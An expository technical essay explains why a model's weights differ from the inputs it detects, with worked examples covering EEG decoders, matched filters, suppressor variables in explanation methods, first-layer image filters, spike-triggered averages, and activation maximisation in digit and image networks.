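The input (1, 2) gets a high score relative to its Euclidean length, but it hardly ever occurs. Channel two has a standard deviation of about 0.39, so a value of 2 is more than five standard deviations from the channel's average.

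The same argument applies to the matched filter in correlated noise. For a signal s and noise covariance Σ, its weights are Σ⁻¹s, which no longer look like the signal. But if the covariance defines length, so that equally probable noise samples have equal length, the filter's preferred input is ΣΣ⁻¹s = s. Computing this input requires the covariance, so a researcher who has only the trained weights cannot do it.

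### Tests on simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression, the two-class version of the softmax classifier, to recover the class. The filters had large weights in the upper right, where there was no signal. Without a penalty on the weights, the filters' correlation with the true signal pattern averaged 0.44. A penalty that favours zero weights raised it to 0.65, and one that favours small weights raised it to 0.76. Converting the filters to patterns raised all the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

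Penalties therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. A good filter may need some channels only to cancel noise, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also notes, even though sparse weights may look easier to interpret.

The true pattern is unknown in real recordings, but EEG patterns can be checked against physics. Electrical activity from different parts of the brain adds up linearly on its way to the scalp, so a single source should produce a smooth map. Haufe and colleagues took a five-minute recording from a person sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed, and extracted five rhythms at around 10 cycles per second. For each rhythm's pattern and filter, they looked for the single electrical source whose predicted map fit best. The patterns correlated with the predicted maps at 0.96 to 0.98, and their sources lay in areas known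 to produce these rhythms. The filters correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, and their best-fitting sources would have been in the skull or skin if the search had included those tissues.

The filter and the pattern differ less in the fMRI demonstration, which used recordings from an anaesthetised macaque, with an electrode in the visual cortex and a scanner measuring the surrounding tissue. Both were strongest near the electrode and showed the scanner signal following neural activity by about five seconds, so reading the filter alone would have given the right location and delay. The filter was noisier, while the pattern showed a smooth response with a later dip at around 15 seconds, which fits what other studies had found.

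### How often do the weights mislead?

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the examples of Haufe and colleagues are special cases with weak signals. They tested the weights on electrocorticography, which records from electrodes inside the skull. As noise, they used a real recording from 38 channels in one resting epilepsy patient. They divided it into 116 trials, assigned these to two invented conditions and added an artificial signal to one condition. They varied the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise level and the number of channels containing it from 2 to all 38.

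They then ranked the channels by weight for a support vector machine and for a second classifier that favours using few channels. Channels without signal seldom ranked among the top ten. False positives occurred mainly when the signal was weak and disappeared when it was strong. Separate tests on each channel, which many researchers treat as the ground truth, also produced false positives, but at high signal strengths.

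This is good evidence that weight maps can be roughly right in practice, but signal strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Making a signal stronger multiplies s by a constant, which doesn't change the direction of Σ⁻¹s. In the two-class example, the class averages are already about three standard deviations apart in channel one, and the ideal weights still favour channel two. The shortage of data probably matters, since Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's classifiers had over 38,000 measurements per trial but only 116 trials. With so little data, a classifier that penalises large weights can't learn the noise covariance well, and if the signal is strong it can classify well without doing so. Its weights then stay closer to the difference between the class averages. More data or a weaker penalty could bring the noise-cancelling weights back.

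### What the pattern leaves out

A pattern describes how the data vary with the output that the decoder computes using its filter. In the heartbeat example, raising channel two by 1 while leaving channel one alone lowers the output by 1. This follows from the filter (1, −1), but it can't be worked out from the pattern (1, 0). Predicting how a loose electrode will affect the decoder's output therefore requires the filter.

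Haufe and colleagues' results support this division of labour. They show that for a decoder fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the label, which can be calculated without training a decoder. In their simulation, these covariances recovered the signal about as well as the converted filters. Three versions of logistic regression with visibly different filters also had almost the same pattern. This similarity helps someone looking for the signal, but it means that the pattern can't be used to tell the three decoders apart.

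Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, go further and argue that noise-cancelling channels are themselves informative. If a channel is unrelated to the stimulus but helps to decode it, it must influence another channel or share a cause with one. They call this "brain state context" and consider it a useful feature of decoders. They also argue that when an experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, every channel that varies with the stimulus is responding to it, directly or indirectly. When the decoder instead predicts a person's later action, a channel in the pattern may have helped to cause the action or may only share a cause with it, and the pattern doesn't show which.

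Errors in the decoder also affect its pattern. If the decoder's output still contains some of the distractor, the channels that record it will show up in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking the decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

The conversion has become a standard tool. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it through a widely used software package, but interprets only the size of each entry, because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices such as which class gets which label.

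### Noise-cancelling inputs in explanation methods

In research on explaining machine-learning models, a suppressor variable is an input that helps only by cancelling noise. Many explanation methods assign each input feature an importance score, and suppressors can get high scores. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works through a linear example with one informative feature and one suppressor. The pattern gives the suppressor zero importance, but two common measures give it a positive score. These measures scramble or remove a feature and record how much the model's output or accuracy worsens. Whether the positive score is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure, since the model does get worse without the suppressor.

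The linear conversion needs a single weight vector, which a nonlinear model doesn't have. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) therefore explain one input at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model that approximates the network near the chosen input, then converts its weights into a pattern using training data from the same neighbourhood.

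Their toy example has three inputs:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the ideal classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. At the input (1, 2, 0), the slopes of this product with respect to the three inputs are (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor x₃ has the same weight as x₂ in magnitude. At every input, the slopes satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the local model's output is this sum times the variance of d, so the pattern's third entry is always zero.

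This calculation uses the covariance of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the data vary about equally in all directions, and the conversion returns the local weights, including the weight on the suppressor. PatternLocal therefore needs a neighbourhood small enough for the linear model to be accurate but large enough to show how the distractor varies.

On test images of simple shapes in noise, PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other explanation methods when the classification rule was nonlinear. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, plain edge detectors did as well or better. The method also relies on training images that line up with one another, so it suits brain scans better than ordinary photographs. Gjølbye and colleagues fit the pattern to the model's output rather than the true label, because a pattern fit to the label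 would explain the task instead of the model.

Suppressors may not be the main problem for image networks. In these networks, the gap between weights and detected signals also affects hidden units and concept directions. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them but could act as a suppressor. A third set had no watermarks.

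The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. When shown a random dog and a random cat, they ranked the dog as more dog-like 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time once the watermark was equally common in both classes. But all five explanation methods gave a visible watermark about twice the importance of an average part of the image, whatever the network had learned. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance score, while whether the watermark had been useful or useless in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. If suppression were the main cause, the watermark should have scored higher in networks trained on the useless watermark than in networks that had never seen one, but it scored lower.

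Clark and colleagues attribute the scores mostly to how conspicuous the watermark is. They also reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones. The pictures stayed the same and the networks were just as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Both methods in effect multiply each pixel's value by a local weight, so a bright pixel can get a high score under one colour code and a low score under the other, even if the network treats the picture the same way.

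## First-layer filters in image networks

Matched filters and brain decoders compute a single weighted sum, while a deep image network stacks many layers with activation functions in between. But each unit in the first layer takes a dot product of its weights with the pixel values before any nonlinearity, so its weights still form a picture of the input it responds to most.

In a convolutional network, a first-layer unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. The usual example is AlexNet, a variant of which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet's first layer as 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels and three colours, or 363 weights each. Each filter moves across the image in steps of 4 pixels and takes a dot product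 with the patch at each position, so its preferred input is a patch rather than a whole image.

### Edges and colours

As Erhan and colleagues note, first-layer filters often become stroke detectors when the training images are digits, and edge detectors when they are photographs. The edge detectors resemble Gabor filters, for which *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula

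G(x, y) = A exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) cos((2π/λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ)

x and y are a pixel's coordinates within the patch. The cosine produces parallel light and dark stripes, and the exponential makes them fade away from the centre. The angle θ sets the stripes' orientation, λ their spacing and φ their position. With φ = 0, a light stripe runs through the centre with a dark one on either side. With φ = π/2, the centre lies between a light and a dark stripe, so the filter responds to an edge. This edge filter's positive and negative weights cancel, so a plain grey patch scores 0 at any brightness. If the light and dark sides of an edge swap places, a positive score becomes negative and ReLU turns it into 0. Detecting both kinds of edge therefore takes two filters with opposite signs.

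Neuroscientists use the same formula to describe simple cells, a well-studied type of neuron in the primary visual cortex.

Some of AlexNet's filters are striped in this way, and others are coloured blobs. The network was too large for one graphics processor, so its designers split it between two that exchanged data only at certain layers. In every training run, the filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour and those on the other largely colour-specific. The filters therefore depend on how the network's layers are connected as well as on the training photographs.

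The photographs clearly affect the filters too. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) took 3.1 million ImageNet patches the size of AlexNet's filters and computed their principal components, the directions in which the patches vary most. AlexNet's colour filters largely follow the two colour directions among the top components. The accompanying picture rescales the colours of each filter separately, so a filter with tiny weights can look as vivid as one with large weights.

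First-layer filters can look different in networks trained on smaller images. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared an untrained network with networks trained on CIFAR-10 with four different learning rules. In all five, the first-layer filters looked like patches of opposing colours rather than oriented stripes. Their average score on a measure of similarity to Gabor filters was 1.99 after standard training and 1.73 for random weights, with standard deviations of about 0.5. Because the untrained filters also looked like colour patches, that appearance alone is not evidence of learning.

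### Templates after preprocessing

Many networks receive transformed pixels rather than raw ones. Suppose a fixed matrix T turns the image p into the network's input Tp. Then

w · (Tp) = (Tᵀw) · p

where Tᵀ is the transpose of T, which has its rows and columns exchanged. The template for the original pixels is therefore Tᵀw rather than w.

Subtracting an average image from the input only adds a constant to a filter's score, so the filter's template is unchanged. AlexNet used no other preprocessing, so its filters are already templates for pixel values. If a network divides each colour channel by its standard deviation, dividing that channel's weights by the same number gives the pixel template.

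Whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels, can change the template completely. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 2.125 and their covariance is 1.875. The matrix with 1.25 on the diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere whitens them. A unit with weights (1, 0) on the whitened data then has three different pictures:

| Picture of the unit | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
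| Weights on the whitened input | 1 | 0 |
| Preferred direction in pixels, at fixed ordinary length | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Preferred direction in pixels, at fixed covariance length | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The unit measures a contrast between the two pixels, even though its weights seem to ignore the second. The last row is the whitened input (1, 0) converted back into pixels by the inverse of T. This row is also the unit's pattern, in the sense used in the previous section. Both its entries are positive because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright together.

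For their photographic data, Erhan and colleagues used 100,000 whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels, so the filters they show are templates for whitened images. Whitening boosts fine detail relative to gradual changes in brightness. The equivalent templates for the original pixels would therefore contain more fine detail than the published pictures.

Negative weights are another difficulty. Once the average has been subtracted, a negative input value means "darker than average", but a pixel can't be darker than black. Under that limit, the best patch for a Gabor filter has hard black and white stripes that extend into the corners.

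Erhan and colleagues searched for the inputs that most activate deeper units in a digit network, and got worse results when they restricted pixels to values between 0 and 1. They argue that a picture of a filter need not be a possible input. That seems right if the picture only has to show which changes to the input raise the unit's score, but then the picture can't serve as an example of what the unit detects.

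### Patch filters in newer networks

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses a linear layer to convert each patch into a list of numbers. Each number is the dot product of one filter and the patch, as *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) explains for a network with 768 filters. Each filter's weights can therefore also be read as the patch it responds to most.

First-layer filters vary a lot in appearance. *MLP-Mixer* (2021) describes a network built from dense layers that learned smooth, Gabor-like filters with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels and the same training images, most of its filters had high frequencies and no clear structure. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) found Gabor-like filters and coloured blobs in a related convolutional network, along with some filters that looked like noise. The filters looked much the same for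 patches of 14 and 7 pixels, although the network was less accurate with larger patches, and the paper warns against reading too much into the filters' appearance. Nordström (2025) reports in *Quick ViTs* that two standard ways of training vision transformers, DINOv2 and DeiT III, lead to visibly different filters.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, shows the principal components of the filters instead of the filters themselves. The components look like plausible building blocks for the fine structure within a patch. But each one combines many filters, so it describes the layer as a whole and may not resemble any single unit's preferred input.

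### Poor-looking filters beneath useful layers

A filter that looks like noise may still be useful to the layers above it. Erhan and colleagues found an example when they compared a deep belief network, which learns to model its training data one layer at a time and without labels, with a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. On photographs, the autoencoders' first layer had Gabor-like filters. The deep belief network's first-layer filters lacked this smooth, sparse structure, and someone who saw only those might have dismissed it as a bad model. But when the researchers used activation maximisation, a search for the input that excites a unit most, they found a mixture of Gabor-like filters and striped gratings in its second layer.

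Simple addition shows how this can happen. Let g be a Gabor filter and n a much stronger noise pattern. The filters g + n and g − n both look like noise. But if a second-layer unit adds their outputs, and the activation functions are roughly linear, it computes

(g + n) · x + (g − n) · x = 2 g · x

which is the score of a clean Gabor filter.

Erhan and colleagues judged the second layer by its appearance too, so their result doesn't show that the layer was good for any particular task. They had chosen the first layer that best reconstructed its input. Similar networks can learn Gabor-like filters, but in these experiments such filters never gave the lowest reconstruction error.

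First layers can also look alike in networks that differ in later layers. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained image networks to imitate a network for event cameras, which record changes in brightness. Imitation alone produced noticeably smoother first-layer filters. When training also used class labels, the filters were about as smooth as a normal network's, and the paper argues that imitation's effect was spread across the layers instead.

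### Averaging the images that excite a unit

A researcher can also look for a unit's preferred input by averaging the image patches that excite it. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, did this for ResNet34, a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet. They ran validation images through the network and took the plain average of all patches for which a unit's output was positive, which they call the mean preferred stimulus image. They compared these averages with the first-layer filters and with the results of activation maximisation.

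In the lower layers, the averages and activation maximisation produced similar images, including oriented stripes and opposing colours. In the higher layers, the averages showed only broad tendencies. Activation maximisation showed more detail there, but its results depended on the settings.

Thirteen first-layer channels in ResNet34 (a channel is one filter's outputs across the image) produced zero for every validation image, so they have no mean preferred stimulus. Their weights can still be displayed as templates, and someone who looked only at the weights would describe what these units detect without noticing that they never respond. Yet adding random positive noise to all 13 channels raised the network's loss, its measure of error, by 1.27. In a version without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next layers, only two channels were inactive, and noise in them had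 practically no effect. Kobayashi and Shouno suspect that later layers use the 13 channels for other features, which reach them through the skip connections.

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) averaged up to 100 image patches per unit. Each patch produced at least 70% of the unit's maximum response, and patches with stronger responses got more weight. In the first layer of a network trained on ImageNet, the averages showed oriented edges in various colours. The average was blurred when a unit's top patches varied a lot.

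Even an exact average of the real images that excite a unit may not equal its filter w. If the data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, the average points along Σw, the direction of the unit's pattern. For the two-pixel unit above, the filter is (1.25, −0.75), but the average points along (1.25, 0.75).

### Spike-triggered averages in neuroscience

Neuroscientists can't usually read a neuron's weights, so they estimate them from averages. They show an animal random stimuli and average those that precede the neuron's spikes. If sₜ is the stimulus before time t and fₜ the number of spikes at that time, the spike-triggered average is

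a = Σₜ fₜsₜ / Σₜ fₜ

Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, proves that the spike-triggered average a points along the weights w under two conditions. The firing rate must depend on the stimulus s only through w · s, and stimuli of equal length must be equally probable. Any stimulus can be written as s = cw + r, with r at right angles to w. Its mirror image cw − r has the same length and the same dot product with w, so it is equally common and causes the same number of spikes on average. Every stimulus has such a partner, and each pair adds up to 2cw, so the whole sum lies along w. The stimuli must be measured as differences from the average brightness, so they too contain negative numbers.

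The sum must also not cancel out. It does for a neuron that squares its dot product, because s and −s then cause the same number of spikes (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, *Spike-triggered neural characterization*).

In *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions*, Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) simulated a neuron with weights (0.3, −0.15) and a ReLU, and estimated the direction of its weights from the average stimulus, weighted by the neuron's response. This worked for white Gaussian noise. Correlated noise pulled the average towards the direction in which the stimuli varied most, and correcting for the covariance fixed this. When the stimulus values were uncorrelated but came from a skewed (exponential) distribution, the average was wrong again, and the covariance correction made no difference. For such noise with mean zero,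 the average points along (1, −0.18) instead of (1, −0.5). Lesica and colleagues removed this error by giving more weight to stimuli that were rare among those of the same length.

For a purely linear neuron, whose response is w · s, the response-weighted average of the stimuli points along Σw whatever the shape of their distribution, so uncorrelated stimuli of equal variance are enough to recover the direction of w. The symmetry of the distribution matters once the response has a threshold or a ceiling. Pixel values in photographs are correlated and asymmetrically distributed, so averages like Kobayashi and Shouno's can't be relied on to recover a filter.

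Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the technique to artificial networks, where the true weights are available for comparison. They fed a million white-noise images to a linear digit classifier and averaged the images it assigned to each class. Used as templates, these averages classified 47.6% of real digits correctly, compared with 83.8% for the classifier's own weights.

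Averages become harder to interpret when a unit combines several filters. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that adds up the responses of four filters with different orientations. Its spike-triggered average was a round spot with a contrasting surround and showed none of those orientations. Units in the higher layers of an image network also combine many filters, which may partly explain why Kobayashi and Shouno's averages became so vague there.

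## Second- and third-layer units in small digit networks

A second-layer unit receives the outputs of the first layer instead of pixels. Its weight vector still identifies a preferred input, but this input is a list of activations, one per first-layer unit, and there may be no image that produces it.

### The absolute-value unit

Take a network with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and two first-layer ReLU units without biases, whose weights are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their outputs are

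h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(−x₁)

A second-layer unit with weights (1, 1) adds the first layer's two outputs. If x₁ is 2, those outputs are (2, 0), and if x₁ is −2, they are (0, 2). The sum is 2 in both cases, so the second-layer unit computes the absolute value of x₁.

Among activations of length 1, (0.71, 0.71) would give the weights (1, 1) their highest score, 1.41. This activation can never occur, because x₁ can't be positive and negative at once, so one of the two outputs is always zero. The highest possible score at length 1 is therefore 1.

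Multiplying the two layers of weights gives 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 0) = (0, 0), a blank template, even though the unit responds to every input in which x₁ isn't zero. The unit has two preferred inputs of length 1, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which cancel when added because they are opposites.

Trained image networks contain similar units. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes "complex Gabor" units in the second layer of InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They respond to an edge whichever side is dark, because they combine pairs of Gabor filters whose light and dark areas are swapped relative to each other.

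In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call the product of several layers' weights "expanded weights". The expanded weights of one InceptionV1 unit, which combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, show that it responds to a lack of colour in the centre. But expanded weights fail for boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture at a given place raises such a unit's response in one context and lowers it in another, and the two effects cancel in the product.

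Negative weights cause a further mismatch, because a ReLU output is never negative. Suppose a second-layer unit has weights v = (2, 1, −2), of length 3. Its ideal activation would need a negative third output. Let v⁺ be the weights with every negative entry replaced by 0, here (2, 1, 0). For any list h of non-negative activations,

v · h ≤ v⁺ · h ≤ ‖v⁺‖ ‖h‖

As long as at least one weight is positive, the best conceivable activation therefore points along v⁺. At length 1 it is (0.89, 0.45, 0), which scores 2.24 instead of 3. The negative weight only keeps the third entry of this activation at zero, but it can matter a great deal for real data because it determines which first-layer unit suppresses the response.

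Even this activation may be impossible to produce, as it is for the absolute-value unit, whose weights are both positive. Wide layers generally have this problem. If 1,000 first-layer units receive 784 pixels, their pre-activations depend on only 784 numbers and can't all vary independently.

### Adding up the filters of the layer below

Despite these problems, weighted sums of first-layer filters can give a good idea of what a second-layer unit responds to. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, trained a deep belief network on 14-by-14-pixel patches of photographs, with a penalty that kept most units inactive most of the time. The 400 first-layer filters resembled Gabor filters. Most second-layer weights were very small, and a few were strongly positive or negative. Multiplying each first-layer filter by its weight to a second-layer unit and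 adding the results produced pictures of long contours, corners and junctions.

Lee and colleagues also measured how the second-layer units responded to drawings of two lines meeting at an angle. The units they show responded most when the lines matched their most strongly weighted filters. This supports reading the pictures as the inputs the units respond to most, at least for units that depend on only a few filters. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* later described a network with a third layer, and Erhan and colleagues report that its designers visualised that layer by extending the same weighted-sum method.

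Erhan and colleagues worked out how these sums relate to the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the unit's score fastest. Suppose the first layer uses sigmoids, written σ, and a second-layer unit has the score

s(x) = v₁σ(w₁ · x) + … + vₘσ(wₘ · x)

Its gradient is

∇s(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ′(wⱼ · x) wⱼ, where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The slope σ′ is 0.25 when the pre-activation is 0. If all the first-layer pre-activations are close to 0, the gradient is about a quarter of Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ, the weighted sum of the filters. The slope falls to 0.105 at ±2 and 0.018 at ±4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat (saturated). A saturated unit's filter contributes very little to the gradient, even if its weight vⱼ is large.

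Erhan and colleagues conclude that the weighted sum points roughly along the gradient when the first-layer units aren't saturated. Strictly, the units' slopes need to be about equal, and a unit with a pre-activation of 2 already has less than half the maximum slope.

The absolute-value network shows how saturation matters. With sigmoids instead of ReLUs, it computes σ(x₁) + σ(−x₁), which is 1 for every input, so the blank template is correct. If both first-layer units have a bias of −4, they are in the flat part of the curve when x₁ is 0. The score is then about 0.04 at x₁ = 0 and 0.50 at x₁ = ±4. The unit again responds to both signs of x₁, but the weighted sum of its filters is still blank.

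With ReLUs, the slope is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so the gradient adds up only the filters of units that are active for the current input. The gradient is in effect a template that depends on the input. For the absolute-value unit, it is (1, 0) when x₁ is positive and (−1, 0) when x₁ is negative.

### Searching for the best image

Activation maximisation avoids the weighted sum by searching directly for the image that most activates a unit. Erhan and colleagues started from an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1. They repeatedly moved the image a small step along the gradient of the unit's pre-activation and rescaled it to the average length of the dataset's images, stopping when the pre-activation hardly rose. For a first-layer unit, the gradient is always the weight vector, so the search ends at the rescaled weights.

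The deep belief network and the stack of denoising autoencoders each had three layers. Erhan and colleagues trained one version of each on 2.5 million handwritten digits, made by distorting MNIST images, and another on the whitened 12-by-12 patches of photographs.

For each second- and third-layer unit, they ran the search from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same picture, and the highest activations were similar. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the image and could easily have many separate peaks.

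Some third-layer images from the digit networks looked like distorted digits, and units trained on photographs included corner detectors. Erhan and colleagues also fed each unit's best image to the other units. Each image mostly produced a strong response only in the unit it was made for, so the images weren't ones that excite every unit.

They then compared the activation maximisation pictures with two alternatives on the second layer of the deep belief network. The first, a weighted sum of the 100 most strongly connected filters, showed only parts of the features that activation maximisation found, and showed them less sharply. For the second, they fixed one unit's output at 1 and sampled images from the network consistent with that value. For digits, the average of these samples almost always looked like a digit or two superimposed digits, whereas activation maximisation showed something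 more like part of a digit. They had no objective measure for deciding which picture was best.

Bayes' rule explains why the two methods can disagree. If h = 1 means that the unit is on,

p(h = 1 | x) = p(x | h = 1) p(h = 1) / p(x)

Activation maximisation searches for the image x with the highest p(h = 1 | x), while sampling draws images from p(x | h = 1). By Bayes' rule, the first quantity is proportional to the second divided by p(x), so activation maximisation favours images that are rare overall. Suppose one image makes up 1% of the data and turns the unit on half the time, while another makes up one millionth of the data and turns it on 99% of the time. Activation maximisation picks the second image, but samples would contain the first about 5,000 times as often. The methods agree if nearly all the images that turn the unit on are alike.

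With larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer led to the same picture. Samples for a given unit also varied so much that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues suspect that the method worked earlier because digits and 12-by-12 patches are relatively simple data.

### When different starts give the same image

Even when all nine starts lead to the same result, the unit may have other preferred inputs. The random starting images were similar to one another because all their pixels were positive. Two such images have a cosine of about 0.75, whereas random images with positive and negative pixels would be almost at right angles. For the absolute-value unit, such starts would all have a positive x₁, so the search would always end at (1, 0) and miss (−1, 0). Similar starts can't fully explain the agreement if the 20-by-20 patches also had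 them, since those searches gave different results.

A unit can also respond almost equally to a range of images, one of which drives it slightly more than the rest. Cadena, Weis and colleagues demonstrate this in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* with a model of a complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a given orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. The model cell's response never dropped below 80% of its maximum as the stripes shifted. Yet when they searched from six random starts for the image that maximizes the response, four searches ended at the same image, which suggested that the cell responds to only one stripe position.

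Cadena and colleagues searched for several images at once, rewarding high activations and a large distance between the two most similar images, as measured by activations in the preceding layer. In one layer of the image network VGG-19, they could at least double this distance, and in some units increase it up to a hundredfold, while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. One unit responded to a dark grid at any position and angle, and another to a circular shape in many colours and sizes. A network with random weights had much less of this flexibility, so training must have produced most of it.

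Searches can also start from a real image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used 120 photographs that strongly activated 12 class units. It changed each photograph substantially without changing the unit's activation. In a separate test, it silenced the unit while keeping the image close to the original.

Some units respond to several kinds of object. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a unit whose nine most activating training images all show human faces, but which also responds to the faces of cats and lions. Another unit responds most strongly to dog faces and also to flowers. The flowers are partly visible in the images from activation maximisation but absent from the unit's nine top training images.

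*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) searched for inputs that maximise a model's predicted response in a face-selective brain area. All the results looked like faces, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing an example by eye from several runs. This produces clearer pictures, but also makes it easier for researchers to pick the image they expected.

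### Making the images look natural

In larger image networks, limiting the length of the image vector is not enough to produce recognisable pictures. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image that looks like coloured noise but that a network classifies as a bell pepper. Yosinski and colleagues write that such images typically contain extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns and copies of small details without overall structure.

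Researchers therefore add a prior, a preference for images with certain natural properties. They usually maximise

a(x) − R(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. The penalty may discourage large pixel values or abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. One can also blur the image after some of the steps, or shift and rotate it at random so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

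For a linear unit, penalising the square of the image's ordinary length leaves the best image pointing along the weights, while penalising the square of its covariance length makes the best image show the unit's pattern instead. For a deeper unit, the image reflects both what the unit responds to and what the penalty favours, and it may be impossible to separate the two.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) optimize an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. They report more natural images for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, though the transformer's images are more abstract and diffuse. But a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so ordinary gradient steps would lead to the same image as optimizing pixels. The improvement probably comes from the random shifts and rotations they also apply, or from giving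 high frequencies smaller steps, as Cadena and colleagues do.

A second network that generates images provides a much stronger prior. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that searches for an input to this generator, a code of 4,096 numbers, that produces an image activating the chosen unit. The resulting images have realistic colours and shapes, but these may come from the generator. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) consider this a key drawback.

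Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to choosing a single best image at all. If p(x) is the distribution of natural images and s(x) a unit's activation, they prefer to draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Even the most probable image under q can be unlike any typical sample. Suppose the data are white noise with 784 pixels of variance 1, the unit is linear with weights of length 3, and β is 1. The most probable image is then the weight vector itself, but a typical sample is the weight vector plus noise of length 28.

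Zhou and colleagues used an image generator to draw such samples for 100 features of the image network DINOv3, each computed from many units. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept. The samples averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO, a form of activation maximisation that keeps the strength of each frequency at natural levels. The compared images had similar activations, so weaker activation doesn't explain the samples' higher ratings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the network responds to.

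### Can the images be trusted?

An image made to maximise the unit for a class often fails to make the network choose that class. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, assigned the intended class to only 29% of MACO's images and 21% of those from a standard frequency-based method. Raising one class unit can raise others even more. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made for the hartebeest unit is likely to also activate the unit for the impala, a similar-looking antelope.

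Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for real reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of the resulting images correctly, and a separate network recognised 67%, compared with 13% for MACO. In a study with 58 participants, people found VITAL's images easier to interpret. But the reference images are photographs of the class or patches that activate the unit, so VITAL's images partly reproduce information the researcher supplied and are weaker evidence than they look of what can be learned from the weights alone.

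Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used activation maximisation to make images for the class units of InceptionV1. They compared the activations these images caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The artificial images scored around 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In many middle layers, an artificial image of a cat caused activations no more similar to those from a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza did.

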